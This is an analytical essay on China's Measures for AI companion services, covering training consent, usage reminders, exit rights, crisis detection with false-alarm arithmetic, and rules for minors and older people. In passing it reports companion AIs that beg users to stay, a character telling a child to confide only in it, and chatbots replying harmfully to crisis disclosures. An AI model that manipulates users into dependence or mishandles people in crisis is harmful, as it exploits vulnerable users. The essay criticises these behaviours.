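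A provider may not give interaction data to a third party unless the law provides for it or the person with rights over the data expressly agrees. This matters to a start-up that runs its companion on another company's model, because it may send that company every message. Chinese data law distinguishes between a contractor that processes data on a client's instructions and a recipient that uses it for its own purposes. The start-up would therefore have a much stronger case for sharing messages without express agreement if its contract barred the other company from training on them.

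Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history, whereas the draft provided only for deletion. The right to copy became important in July 2026, when users exported chats with characters that companies were withdrawing. A copied chat does not preserve the character, because the model and its settings stay with the company.

Deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and Article 16 does not make clear whether a user can also delete notes that the companion has derived from the chat, such as "jokes calm her down". Cui Jingzi, in the Legal Daily, calls for clear limits on long-term memory and user profiles, and for clarity about when the law requires a provider to keep data. Zhang Li told the same newspaper that it is legally imprecise to say data "belongs to the user". In Zhang's view, users have rights over their personal information, but a single user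 cannot simply claim a company's lawfully developed model parameters or properly anonymised data.

### Consent to training

The draft would have barred providers from training models on any interaction data without the user's separate consent, meaning consent to that specific use rather than acceptance of general terms. Existing standards let companies collect chats for training by default if users could opt out. Singer and Sheehan called the draft's consent requirement a prime candidate for softening or removal because it would burden China's AI industry.

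Singer and Sheehan were right that the clause would change. The final Article 16 requires separate consent only for interaction data that is the user's sensitive personal information. For other chats, the 2025 standard still requires a convenient way to opt out, for example within four clicks of the main screen. Unless the law provides otherwise, the standard also requires consent, though not separate consent, before a company trains on ordinary personal information.

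Much of what people tell a companion is sensitive under the Personal Information Protection Law, which defines sensitive information as data whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Its examples include health, religious belief, financial accounts and movements, as well as all personal information about children under 14. "I started antidepressants in March" clearly qualifies, and an account of someone's sex life probably does, but "I had noodles for lunch" does not. "I cry every night" is uncertain because it describes a mood but may reveal an illness, and a month of such messages reveals more than one does.

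The change therefore helps general chatbots more than companions. A companion company can train more freely on small talk and invented adventures, but the conversations that would best teach a model to comfort people often need separate consent. The user also cannot always give that consent. If she describes her sister's bipolar disorder, for example, she cannot consent for her sister. Article 16 mentions only the user's sensitive information, but the standard requires separate consent from each person whose sensitive information is in the training data, unless a legal exception applies.

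A provider must have software or staff examine intimate conversations to separate out the sensitive messages. It could instead ask every user for separate consent, leave real chats out of training, or anonymise them. Anonymising a chat often takes more than removing names, because a distinctive story of bereavement can identify the person who told it.

The standard gives providers a strong reason to be cautious. Assessors sample at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains sensitive information must have separate consent or another legal basis. If one item in a thousand lacked both, a random sample of 4,000 would miss the problem only about 2 per cent of the time. However, the sample could easily miss a small number of user chats in a huge pre-training dataset. CSET also says, in an introduction to its translation of the standard, that it is unclear how enforceable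 the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

A user can rarely tell whether a company has trained on her chats. Cui argues that confiding in a companion does not amount to general permission for training or marketing. If a user sues over misuse of her personal information, the company must prove that it was not at fault. But Cui points out that the user must still prove that she suffered harm and that the misuse caused it.

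## Reminders, exit and the duty to act on a user's distress

Providers of AI companions need their users' intimate messages to comply with the Measures as well as to train models. Articles 13 and 18 require a provider to act when it discovers that a user is in distress or becoming dependent, and it can usually discover this only from what the user writes. Article 19 applies when a user leaves. All three articles cover adults as well as minors.

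### One long evening

Suppose the 30-year-old opens her companion app at seven in the evening. Article 18 requires the provider to take effective measures to alert her that she is interacting with an AI service and not a natural person, in addition to labelling AI content. The 2025 draft also required a pop-up on first use and at every new login. The final text dropped that requirement, so a permanent line above the chat is probably enough. But she would not see that line during a voice call with the phone in her pocket, so "effective" arguably calls for a spoken notice in that case.

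At half past eight, she mentions she has cancelled dinner with a friend to keep chatting and won't answer a job offer until the companion tells her what to do. A provider that discovers signs of excessive dependence or addiction must remind the user, through a pop-up or an equally conspicuous notice, that the content is AI-generated.

The provider has to judge whether two such remarks are enough. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, dependence often meant that people turned to the AI more and more for support, reassurance or help with personal difficulties. To see such an increase, the provider would have to compare this evening with earlier ones. Some signs never appear in the chat. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, had a panic attack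 after waking up and finding the site unavailable, and the company's records might show only a failed login.

Shortly after nine, she has been chatting for more than two hours, and the provider must draw her attention to the time, either in the dialogue or with a pop-up. Under the Japanese translation, the provider must do this every two hours, so she would get a second notice shortly after eleven. The English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) omits "every" and could be read as requiring only one notice. Repetition makes more sense, because a user needs the notice more in her fifth hour than in her third. The Measures do not define "continuous" use, and if a ten-minute break restarted the count, few people would ever see a notice.

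Under the draft, the pop-up would have told users to pause. The final text only requires a reminder to pay attention to how long they have been using the service. Xinhua summarised the rules as requiring platforms to limit excessive use, which is too strong for adults, since they can dismiss every notice and keep talking. The final text also expressly allows the notice to appear in the dialogue. A companion could therefore say "we've been talking for two hours, and I've loved every minute", which mentions the time but also gives the user a reason to stay. A plain pop-up from the company avoids this problem.

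Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit and to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether through the app's window, by voice, with a keyword or by other means. Providers may not obstruct the user's exit by keeping the interaction going. The draft also banned obstruction but did not mention continued conversation as a form of it. The new wording is well suited to a companion that begs a user to stay when she says she is going to bed.

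### Recognising a goodbye

A typed goodbye can be harder to recognise than a tap on an exit button. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, such as "gtg" for "got to go". They found one in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations with each of two newer companions. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in the longest conversations. Heavy users are therefore the most likely to say goodbye, so a provider that responded only to the exit button would fail many of the people Article 19 should help most.

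A list of keywords would miss "my eyes are closing" as a sign that the user wants to leave. It would also end the game when a user playing a detective tells a suspect "I'm leaving". The provider could have the language model judge from context, or ask the user whether to end the chat. Asking once is reasonable after an ambiguous line, but after "good night, I'm going to bed" it only delays the user's exit.

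Read literally, the duty to stop promptly might forbid the companion even to say good night. That would be strange, because a short farewell that needs no answer obstructs nobody, and sudden silence could hurt someone who is attached to the character. "Sleep well" should be acceptable, while "sleep well, but can I tell you something first?" invites the user to stay. Companies have their own reason to avoid the second kind, because coercive or needy farewells did the most to turn users against the app in the final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

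Article 19 does not cover what happens after a user leaves. If the service sends her a message late that night saying "I can't sleep without you", it does not obstruct her exit, because she has already left. A regulator would have to treat the message as an attempt to induce emotional dependence under Article 8, or as evidence of a forbidden goal under Article 10.

### Do reminders help?

The dependence reminder makes sense if people become less attached when reminded that their companion is a machine. Two American researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, dispute this in an opinion paper published in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that they cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots grew attached even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

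They also think a reminder could strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it will not judge them, tease them or tell other people, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. Campos-Castillo said in an interview for *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026) that reminders might therefore increase both dependence and the amount of private information people disclose.

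The two researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it is not human. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad that there seemed to be nobody but an AI to vent to. A pop-up would have confronted that person with the same painful fact. At the extreme, the researchers fear that an isolated user told that her companion cannot be reached in this reality might think of suicide as a way to join it. One young person who died by suicide had expressed a wish to join a companion this way in a final message.

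This is a serious warning, but it rests mostly on inference. The paper is a commentary, not a trial of reminders, and a single death with several possible causes cannot show what effect a pop-up reminder would have. Users who tell a researcher that their companion is software may also lose sight of that at midnight, after four hours of romantic conversation. Reminders might help with that lapse even if they correct no false belief.

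Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended reminders in Xinhua. Liu wants systems to tell users "This is a machine, not a real person" when they begin to confuse virtual bonds with real ones, and to encourage them to see friends and family. Such a reminder gives confused users information they lack. But dependence triggers the Article 18 pop-up whether or not the user is confused, so it will reach many people who already know they are talking to a machine, including the isolated users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

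Their objections apply less to the two-hour notice. People do lose track of time, and a notice about the time need not mention that the companion is an AI. Gambling operators use similar pop-ups to interrupt long sessions. The notice may still come at a bad moment, such as when a user is describing her mother's funeral.

Article 18 leaves providers some room to reduce these risks, because it only requires a reminder that AI generates the content and prescribes no exact words. New York, by contrast, requires companion platforms to remind users at least every three hours that the AI cannot feel human emotion, which is close to telling a lonely person that nobody cares. A provider in China could add Liu's suggestion to call a friend, or wait a few minutes for an upset user to calm down, though a long delay would be hard to reconcile with the duty to remind users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo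 want research on when to send reminders and when to hold them back. The provider of a large companion app could test this by randomly varying the wording and timing, then later asking consenting users how they felt and whether they had seen friends.

### Emergency contacts

When a user is in danger, the Measures require providers to do more than issue a reminder. To prepare for this, Article 12 makes providers sign a service agreement with each user at registration and require necessary information "such as users' age, guardians, or emergency contacts", in Geopolitechs' translation. The draft required contacts at registration only from minors and older people.

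The words "necessary" and "or" leave some doubt about whether every adult must name a contact. A provider could argue that adults need only give their age. But without a contact, the provider cannot make the call that Article 13 may later require, so it is safer to ask everybody for one.

The Measures do not require the provider to check the number or to ask the named person's permission. The 30-year-old could enter the number of her own second phone, or name a boyfriend and forget to change the entry after he becomes the reason for her distress. The form is hardest to fill in for users who turn to a companion because they have nobody else.

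OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users nominate another adult as a contact. The nominee must accept within a week for the feature to become active, and either person can end the arrangement later. This should produce better contacts than a compulsory form, because both people have thought about it. But a user who never opens the feature's settings page has no contact when she needs one.

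### Calming words or a call to the family

Article 13 requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly and respond to them, while protecting privacy and personal information. It distinguishes two levels of danger. If a provider discovers that a user has developed extreme emotions, it must promptly generate content that soothes her and encourages her to seek help. For example, if she writes "I can't stop crying and I hate everyone", the companion should comfort her and suggest someone she could talk to, but the provider does not have to contact her family.

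The second level covers threats to life or health and major loss of property. The provider must then intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

"I'm going to kill myself tonight" plainly reaches this level. The case is less clear if she writes that she has found a new home for her cat and finished letters to her parents. In Geopolitechs' translation, the level applies only when a user "clearly expresses an intention", and she has stated none. In the Japanese translation, a life-threatening situation must be clearly apparent, and her messages may meet that test. Even on the narrower reading, the provider cannot ignore them, because it has a general duty to identify and respond to risks. The companion could ask her directly whether she is thinking of suicide, and her answer might settle which level applies.

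The rule on property goes further than the draft, which required a call about money only when the user was an older person. For other adults, the draft prescribed calming words and an offer of professional help. The final text extends the call to everyone and covers losses that have already happened. A quick call to her sister could protect the 30-year-old's savings if a stranger on the phone is persuading her to transfer them to a "safe account". But if she lost the money on shares last month and is ashamed of it, the call would reveal the loss to her family too late to prevent it. The Measures do not define a "major" loss, and a month's wages may be major for some users but not others.

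Articles 13 and 19 seem to conflict when a user who has talked about dying writes "goodbye, you won't hear from me again". She is asking to leave, but she may also be announcing a suicide. The provider can satisfy both articles without requiring her to keep chatting, by stopping the character, leaving a crisis line number on the screen and contacting the person she named.

The draft would also have imposed a harsher measure, requiring a provider that found a serious safety risk in a user to restrict, suspend or end that user's service and report to the authorities. A suicidal person could have lost their AI companion during a crisis and been reported to the authorities. Article 24 of the final text instead covers major risks in the service and does not mention such a report, although it still allows the provider to stop serving users.

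### Why the draft wanted a human to take over

The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and to prepare reply templates for dangerous situations. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation. Safety assessments had to cover these takeovers.

Research on how chatbots respond to people in crisis shows why the drafters might have wanted a person to step in. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages, some explicit and some veiled, to five companion apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a literature review, recounts a test in which someone posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot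 replied that this showed how much the child cared about connection, "and that's really kind of beautiful".

Some of this evidence concerns older systems. The review cites one explanation, that chatbots could not remember earlier conversations, but many companion chatbots now can. More capable models have other dangers, however. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study of 9,000 standardised responses in which commercial chatbots sometimes gave information that could make a suicide attempt more lethal. It also cites work showing that chatbots fail to direct people in crisis to adequate help.

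Singer and Sheehan report that Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, objected to the takeover rule. He argued that a stranger suddenly appearing in a sensitive conversation that the user thought was private could make matters worse. A woman who has told only her AI companion that she wants to die would learn that the company had been watching. She might close the app and tell nobody else. Singer and Sheehan also called the requirement logistically complicated, since a suitable person would have to be available whenever a user mentioned suicide.

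Daum's objection is strongest when the stranger joins without warning or writes as the character. It is weaker if the user was told at registration that this could happen, the stranger introduces herself, and the user can refuse. Some commercial chatbots already offer immediate contact with mental health professionals, though usually for a fee.

The final text dropped the takeover, the templates and the express duty to assess emotions. Geopolitechs counts the takeover among the rigid requirements that the agencies relaxed. Providers may still use all three, and many will need some form of assessment, because they must notice extreme emotions before they can soothe them. A fixed reply is easy to check in advance, but it can make a warm companion suddenly sound cold. *From Reliance to Overreliance* found that changes in an AI's behaviour could hurt users who had grown used to its affection.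 A reply the model writes itself can keep the familiar tone, but the model may handle crises badly.

### When most alarms are wrong

The provider depends on software to find users in danger because there is no human in each conversation. When such danger is rare, most of the software's alerts will be false alarms, even if the software is good.

Suppose a companion app has 1,000,000 users, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000 people, are at acute risk of suicide in a given month. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the people at risk and 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore finds 900 people at risk, misses 100, and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 users. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are correct.

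If *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of them the detector catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct alarms is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Catching every person at risk would raise this proportion only from 8 to 9 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of the users who are not at risk, or roughly one in 1,100.

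The provider could also run the same detector only on users whom it knows to have a serious mental illness, or have a person check each alarm. The table assumes that 20,000 users have such an illness and that 400 of the 1,000 people at risk are among them. It also assumes that a reviewer confirms 90 per cent of the correct alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones.

| Method | People at risk identified | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
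|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software checks everyone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Software checks only the 20,000 | 360 | 196 | 65% |
| Software checks everyone, then a person reviews each alarm | 810 | about 500 | 62% |

These figures are hypothetical, and the real ones could be better or worse. Article 13 also helps by reserving the call to a contact for clear cases, because software can detect "I'm going to kill myself" more reliably than it can estimate who is at risk. But that sentence may be a song lyric, part of a crime story or an exaggeration about an exam. A detector that relies on clear statements also misses people who never make them.

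### The privacy of the other 999,000

The first method scans the conversations of a million people to find 1,000 at risk. The scan alone reveals nothing to another person. Attaching a label such as "suicidal" to a named user is more intrusive, because the label is sensitive health information even if it is wrong, and an employee, a hacker or a later advertising system might access it.

Scanning only people with a known illness leaves most users unscanned, but the provider must first find out who is ill. The screening that 董 and 汪 propose could supply that information. Even then, the scan in the example would miss the 600 at-risk people with no known illness.

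A call to an emergency contact is the most serious disclosure. Under Article 16, it requires a legal basis or express agreement, which providers can ask for at registration. The Personal Information Protection Law also allows companies to process personal information without consent when this is necessary in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property. This exception applies much more clearly to a suicide threat than to stock market losses that have already happened.

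A false alarm can do lasting damage. A mother might learn from the call that her daughter has an AI girlfriend, and that her daughter is gay. A violent husband might learn that his wife has been confiding in someone. Users who hear such stories may stop telling their companion when they are desperate, which would make their distress harder to detect. The provider can limit the harm by telling the contact only that the user may need support. Similarly, OpenAI tells the contact in general terms that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but shares no chat details or transcript.

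### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can tolerate many false alarms if its response does little harm when mistaken. If the companion asks 9,990 people who are not suicidal whether they are all right, most will lose a few seconds, but mistakenly phoning their families would cause a great deal of fear and expose many secrets. Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University of China, suggested in Xinhua that providers give supportive replies for general risks and alert designated contacts in more serious cases. The two levels in Article 13 already follow this pattern, and a provider can add steps between them. It might first ask a direct question, then show a crisis line, then offer to connect the user with a counsellor, and call the user's contact only if the danger is clear.

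The provider can also tell the user before it contacts anyone. ChatGPT does this under the Trusted Contact scheme, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation herself. A warning lets a novelist explain that she was writing dialogue, but it also lets someone who is determined to die deny any such intent, so the provider should not treat every denial as conclusive.

Human review removes most of the false alarms in the example, and it avoids much of Daum's objection because the reviewer never enters the conversation. OpenAI has a small team of trained reviewers check every case before it sends a notice, and tries to finish within an hour. Someone still reads the user's most private messages, though, and users should know this when they sign up. Reviewers also make mistakes, and in the table they wrongly clear 90 people whom the software had correctly identified.

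A large company can manage the reviews. At ten minutes each, the 10,890 monthly alarms would take 1,815 hours to review, which is work for about 11 full-time staff. An app with 100,000 users would have enough work for only one reviewer, who could not cover every night of the month. Small providers could share an on-call service if users expressly agree to let it see their messages or the law allows it. Article 13 requires providers to contact the family "promptly" but sets no specific deadline. If a user says she will die tonight and no reviewer is available, the provider should call her family without waiting for a review.

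## Special rules for minors and older people

Article 14 of the Measures bars providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual intimate relationship, in which the AI plays a relative, a romantic partner or a similar role. The ban applies even if the minor's parents agree. Adults may use these services, subject to the reminders and crisis procedures that apply to every user.

### Partners, relatives and friends

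The 2025 draft would have allowed "emotional companionship services" for minors with a guardian's explicit consent, and it did not single out the roles of partner or relative. The final text is stricter about those roles but less strict about everything else for teenagers aged 14 and over.

| User | 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; other human-like services with a guardian's consent |
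| 14 to 17 | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; other human-like services without consent |
| Older people | No simulated relatives or people with a "specific relationship" to the user | Simulated relatives allowed, with guidance and warnings |

The Measures name virtual relatives and virtual partners as examples of the banned relationships, but they do not define the category. How a character treats the user is a better test than its label, which can be misleading. The Chinese word for "older brother", 哥哥, is also a flirtatious way to address a young man, and in July 2026 Beijing Daily found many characters presented as a "brother", "guardian" or "family member" under romance tags. A "genius inventor" who answers a teenager as her boyfriend is a virtual partner, whatever the app calls him. An AI that reads the mother's lines to help a 12-year-old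 rehearse a school play is hardly a virtual relative.

It is less clear whether AI friendship is banned for minors. A best friend is intimate in the ordinary sense, but Article 14 expressly provides for other human-like services for minors, and that category would have little in it if friendship were banned too. An AI friend that asks a 15-year-old how her exam went is therefore probably lawful. One that tells her to share her secrets with nobody else comes close to inducing emotional dependence, which Article 8 restricts for users of any age.

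### Consent and guardian controls

A provider needs the consent of a parent or other guardian before offering any other human-like service to a child under 14. Article 17 also requires a guardian's consent to process the child's personal information, as the Personal Information Protection Law already did. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, told the Beijing News that the line at 14 protects young children strictly while respecting older minors' right to develop in a digital world. That explains why there are two age groups, but the drafters probably took the specific age of 14 from the Personal Information Protection Law.

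Every provider must also build a minor mode. In late 2024, CAC guidelines expanded the earlier "youth mode" for apps to cover devices and app stores too, according to 21st Century Business Herald. For human-like services, Article 14 requires the mode to include regular reminders of reality and options to limit time. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Unlike the limits on video games, Article 14 sets no maximum number of hours.

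An overview shows parents less than a transcript would, which leaves a teenager some privacy. Alerts can still cause harm, for example when a 16-year-old tells an AI friend that he is afraid of his father when the father drinks. If the father is the registered guardian, an alert that repeats this could put the boy in danger. The Measures do not address this case, so a provider would have to word its alerts in general terms or find another adult to contact.

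The controls also work only if parents use them. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in December 2025 that only a little over 30 per cent of families whose children had used AI had set rules for using it.

Article 17 adds compliance audits, in which the provider or an outside firm checks whether the provider handles minors' personal information lawfully. An auditor might look for missing consent records, or for a 12-year-old's chats in the training data, but would not examine whether the companion makes children dependent. The draft required an audit every year. The final text instead refers to national rules, and the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online already require annual audits. The final text also drops the draft's express right for guardians to have a child's chats deleted, and its requirement that providers get a guardian's separate consent before sharing data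 collected in minor mode.

### Identifying minors without trapping adults

Providers must take effective measures to identify minors while protecting users' privacy. They can check an identity document, infer age from conversations, or do both. Once a provider identifies a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other measures under national rules, and it must offer a way to appeal. The draft required the switch for a "suspected" minor, but the Japanese translation of the final text omits that word, so a provider can arguably ask for more evidence before acting.

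Software that infers users' ages from their chats will wrongly flag some adults as minors. A school teacher who talks about homework every night, for example, could easily be flagged. Suppose an app has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its software detects 90 per cent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so one in three flagged users would be an adult.

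If an app mistakes the teacher for a minor, she could lose access to its characters. Beijing Daily reported that after one app registered a user as a minor, the characters he had talked to for a long time vanished from his page. Article 21 requires providers to publish a procedure and a deadline for handling appeals, but it sets no deadline itself. The teacher can prove her age with her identity card, but this links her legal name to conversations she may have had under a nickname. A provider could avoid this by using an outside service that confirms only that she is over 18.

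### What the survey of minors can show

The most widely quoted evidence for protecting minors is a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center, which Xinhua cited on the day the Measures took effect.

Sun Hongyan, who led the survey, describes it in the journal People's Education. Her team used multistage random sampling to choose 8,563 pupils from urban and rural schools in seven provinces and municipalities. Of these, 21.5 per cent said they wanted to chat with AI rather than real people, and 29.0 per cent said AI's assessment of them would change how they saw themselves.

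Random sampling makes these figures more reliable than those of an online poll that anyone can answer. In a simple random sample of 8,563 pupils, the margin of error for a result of 21.5 per cent would be less than one percentage point. Sampling in stages increases the error, but probably not enough for the true share to be a tenth instead of a fifth. A larger uncertainty is whether all the pupils answered these questions or only those who had used AI, which Sun's article does not specify. Just over 60 per cent had used it, so if only they answered, 21.5 per cent of them would be roughly one pupil in seven or eight.

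The survey can therefore show that the wish to talk to AI instead of people is common among pupils in those provinces, but not what caused it. The share of pupils who chose AI over people was 29.6 percentage points higher among those under great psychological stress than among those under little stress, and 25.1 points higher among those with very bad relationships with their parents than among those with very good ones. Sun's interpretation that good family relationships protect children is plausible, but a child who withdraws into an app may also quarrel more with her parents. The researchers questioned each pupil only once, so they could not establish which came first.

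Among pupils whose parents firmly opposed AI, 36.6 per cent wanted to rely on it instead of thinking for themselves, compared with 19.5 per cent of those whose parents supported and discussed its use. This seems to count against strict bans, and Sun suggests that prohibition may lead children to hide their use. Alternatively, parents may have turned against AI because their child was already misusing it.

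The published questions are also about AI in general and do not compare 17-year-olds with adults. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence for addressing children's reliance on AI than for banning virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18.

Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion but don't fill that gap. 董 and 汪 cite Chinese media reports from June 2025 that the companion app Zhumengdao had led a 10-year-old girl to harm herself. A single case can show that a danger exists, but not how common it is. In September 2026, China Youth Daily reported on a study by the Communist Youth League and China's internet statistics agency, based on more than 49,000 questionnaires. It found that 23.1 per cent of minors online worried about becoming psychologically dependent on AI, while 64.2 per cent admitted that they lacked self-control with short videos. The first figure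 measures worry about dependence, not dependence itself, and by the minors' own account short videos are the more common problem.

The argument for a special ban therefore rests mainly on child development. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, told the Beijing News that minors have not yet formed their values, their ways of dealing with people or their resistance to emotional pressure, so constant approval from an AI can affect them more deeply. This is a reasonable ground for caution, because a virtual partner might shape how a teenager expects people to treat her, and if that fear is mistaken, the ban only makes her wait a few years. But the argument draws on general psychology, and nobody quoted in these reports cites a trial of virtual partners on teenagers, which would be hard to justify ethically.

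### How minor mode worked after July 2026

Providers had built minor modes before the Measures took effect, but their restrictions varied. On 14 July, the day before, Southern Metropolis Daily published a test of ten companion apps. All ten had a minor mode, but only two checked users' identities, and none completely blocked virtual partners or relatives. Several refused to play a parent but readily played an older brother or sister. One character playing a father told the supposed child to confide only in him from then on.

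Two days later, Beijing Daily found tighter limits. Xingye closed its minor mode from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and asked for a guardian's name, identity number and phone number. Zhumengdao allowed minors 40 minutes a day, with a reminder to rest every 15 minutes, and capped their spending at 50 yuan per payment and 200 yuan a month. It also divided minors into three age bands. Users aged 9 to 15 could choose from only a few characters, including farming and Tang dynasty life simulators. The Measures require a guardian's consent for the 13-year-olds in this band but not for the 15-year-olds, though Zhumengdao asked for guardians' details anyway.

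Maoxiang's minor mode showed an English tutor and a physics teacher, but neither would open. The app EVE admitted only adults and checked every user's identity at login. Excluding minors altogether is the simplest way to comply with the ban, but it also removes the milder companionship that Article 14 permits, such as an AI friend for a 16-year-old.

After a month, the Beijing News tested eight apps and found less favourable results. Two required users to verify their real names, neither with face recognition, and minors could still get into the adult versions of all eight. The newspaper did not name the apps, so its figures cannot be compared directly with July's to see whether checks had become more common.

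The reporters also interviewed a pupil in her last year of junior middle school who had used one companion app for two years and nine months. She still used its adult version for two or three hours on school days and at least five in the holidays, and said she had become emotionally dependent on her characters. The minor mode offered her stories about friendship, while the adult mode offered romance and had no time limit. Her parents did not know. A minor mode with almost no content may pass inspection, but it gives a teenager like her a strong reason to leave it.

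Even in minor mode, a character in one app took on a romantic role with a reporter. Over 11 exchanges, the app also recommended paid extras three times, including a set of cards that cost about 3.5 yuan to view. Article 14 requires spending controls for guardians but does not forbid such offers, so a parent who never opens the settings would not stop them.

Better age checks would close part of the gap, and commentators in several of these reports called for them, but such checks would also require every adult to prove their age more often and more intrusively. Failures to enforce the ban on romantic roles in minor mode are the hardest to excuse, because the provider already knows it is treating the user as a child and needs no further age checks.

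### A 17-year-old and a bereaved child

The Measures bar minors from having AI romantic partners, although Chinese law does not stop a 17-year-old from having a human one. The draft allowed AI partners with parental consent, but the final text does not. A girl who has had an AI boyfriend since she was 16 would therefore lose access to it once her app identified her as a minor, even if she was a month from turning 18 and her parents approved. The ban would still apply if she had left school at 16 and supported herself, though the Civil Code would then treat her as having the full legal capacity of an adult, so she could sign a lease.

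A fixed age limit is easy to apply, but any limit will look arbitrary to those just below it. This one would be more persuasive if the rules eased as a user approached 18. The provider could let her keep the character as a friend, explain why the character has changed, and save the old chats until she turns 18. The Measures require none of this. Researchers could at least use the limit to gather evidence that is now missing, by comparing consenting users just under and just over 18, who differ little except in what the law lets them use.

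Providers may not offer virtual relatives to minors. For example, a provider may not offer a nine-year-old boy an AI that speaks in his dead mother's voice and remembers family stories, even if his father consents and a grief counsellor supervises. The boy's 19-year-old sister may use the same simulation.

Caution with the boy is reasonable. He may not fully understand that death is final, and a simulated mother who answers every evening could make that harder to grasp. He could also lose her again if the company closed the service. But the ban also excludes careful uses. A hospital that offered a simulation only to its own patients might argue that the Measures do not apply because it is not serving the public. An ordinary app could not make that argument, but it could offer the boy a character that asks what his mother used to cook and helps him write it down, as long as the character never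 claims to be her.

The ban on virtual relatives also covers AI copies of living parents. CCTV described AI characters that copy a parent's voice and manner to keep a child company, which some users promoted online as "emotional stand-ins". A father who works in a distant city might set one up for his daughter, meaning well, but she might come to prefer it to him because it is never tired. Sun recommends that parents who work away from home call every day instead, even if the conversation is short.

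### Older people and simulated relatives

Article 15 sets much lighter requirements for services to older people than those for minors. Providers must guide older users towards healthy use, display safety risks prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their rights. The Measures do not define an older person, although China's law on older people's rights covers people aged 60 and over. They require providers to identify minors but not older users.

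A conspicuous warning might be a notice in large type that the AI can be wrong about medicine. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), an article in Beijing Review, describes a 78-year-old retired teacher who asks an AI whether she can take her blood pressure tablets with cold medicine. She likes that it stays patient when she forgets an answer and asks again. Her children cannot always be with her, and she says she feels more at ease with it around. Her case illustrates the appeal of a patient AI rather than a simulated relative, because she uses a general assistant with no family persona.

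The draft would have banned providers from simulating an older user's relatives or people with a "specific relationship" to the user, a phrase broad enough to include an old friend. The final text omits the ban. The agencies' text gives no reason, and 董 and 汪, who discuss other changes from the draft, do not mention this one.

Several explanations are possible, all of them inferences. Article 6 encourages companionship for older people, and a familiar voice may comfort them more than a stranger's. A ban based on age would also have treated competent adults like children, by stopping a woman of 70, but not a woman of 50, from talking to a simulation of her dead son. And the drafters may have decided that other provisions, such as the ban on manipulating users into harmful decisions, cover the worst abuses.

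The case for the ban was nevertheless serious. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Chinese users have already recreated dead relatives with customised voices and personalities. Suppose a 74-year-old widow talks every evening to an AI that plays her dead son. She may know what it is and value it as she values his photographs. But if her memory is failing, the simulation may persuade her that he is alive, and a reply such as "I'll be home for the Spring Festival" would then lead her to wait for him.

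An older woman who mistakes a simulation for her son can be in more danger if he is alive and busy in another city. She might tell the simulation about a pain in her chest and believe that her family knows. Article 13 would require the provider to contact someone if her life were clearly in danger, but a vague complaint might not meet that standard.

Fraud is the other risk. A service that simulates a woman's son and asks her to buy credit to keep talking would exploit her love for him, and Article 8 would probably prohibit this if she lost money. A criminal who stole the son's voice and the family stories could do more harm by impersonating him on the phone, and a woman used to hearing her son from a machine might be slower to doubt the caller. The ban would have kept law-abiding companies from assembling such material, but it could not have stopped criminals from cloning a voice.

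Allowing the simulation with conditions seems better than banning it or relying on Article 15 alone. The provider could forbid the character to discuss money or promise visits, and have it tell the mother to ring her real family when she mentions her health. If the character used a living son's voice, the son should agree first. The CAC's draft rules on digital virtual humans, which 段 and colleagues describe as filling the gap between chat and physical robots, would add protection for the person imitated. They would do less to protect a mother who can no longer tell the simulation from her real family.

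### Should mental state count as well as age?

董 and 汪's main criticism of the special rules is that they rely on age, although a user's mental state can matter more to their safety. The Measures sort users into minors, adults and older people, so an adult with an intellectual disability or a serious mental illness gets only the protection that every adult gets. Under the Civil Code, by contrast, a person's capacity to make legally binding choices depends on both age and mental state. The two scholars also cite the European Union's AI Act, which recognises vulnerability from disability and from social or economic circumstances, and Vietnam's AI law, which includes people without legal capacity.

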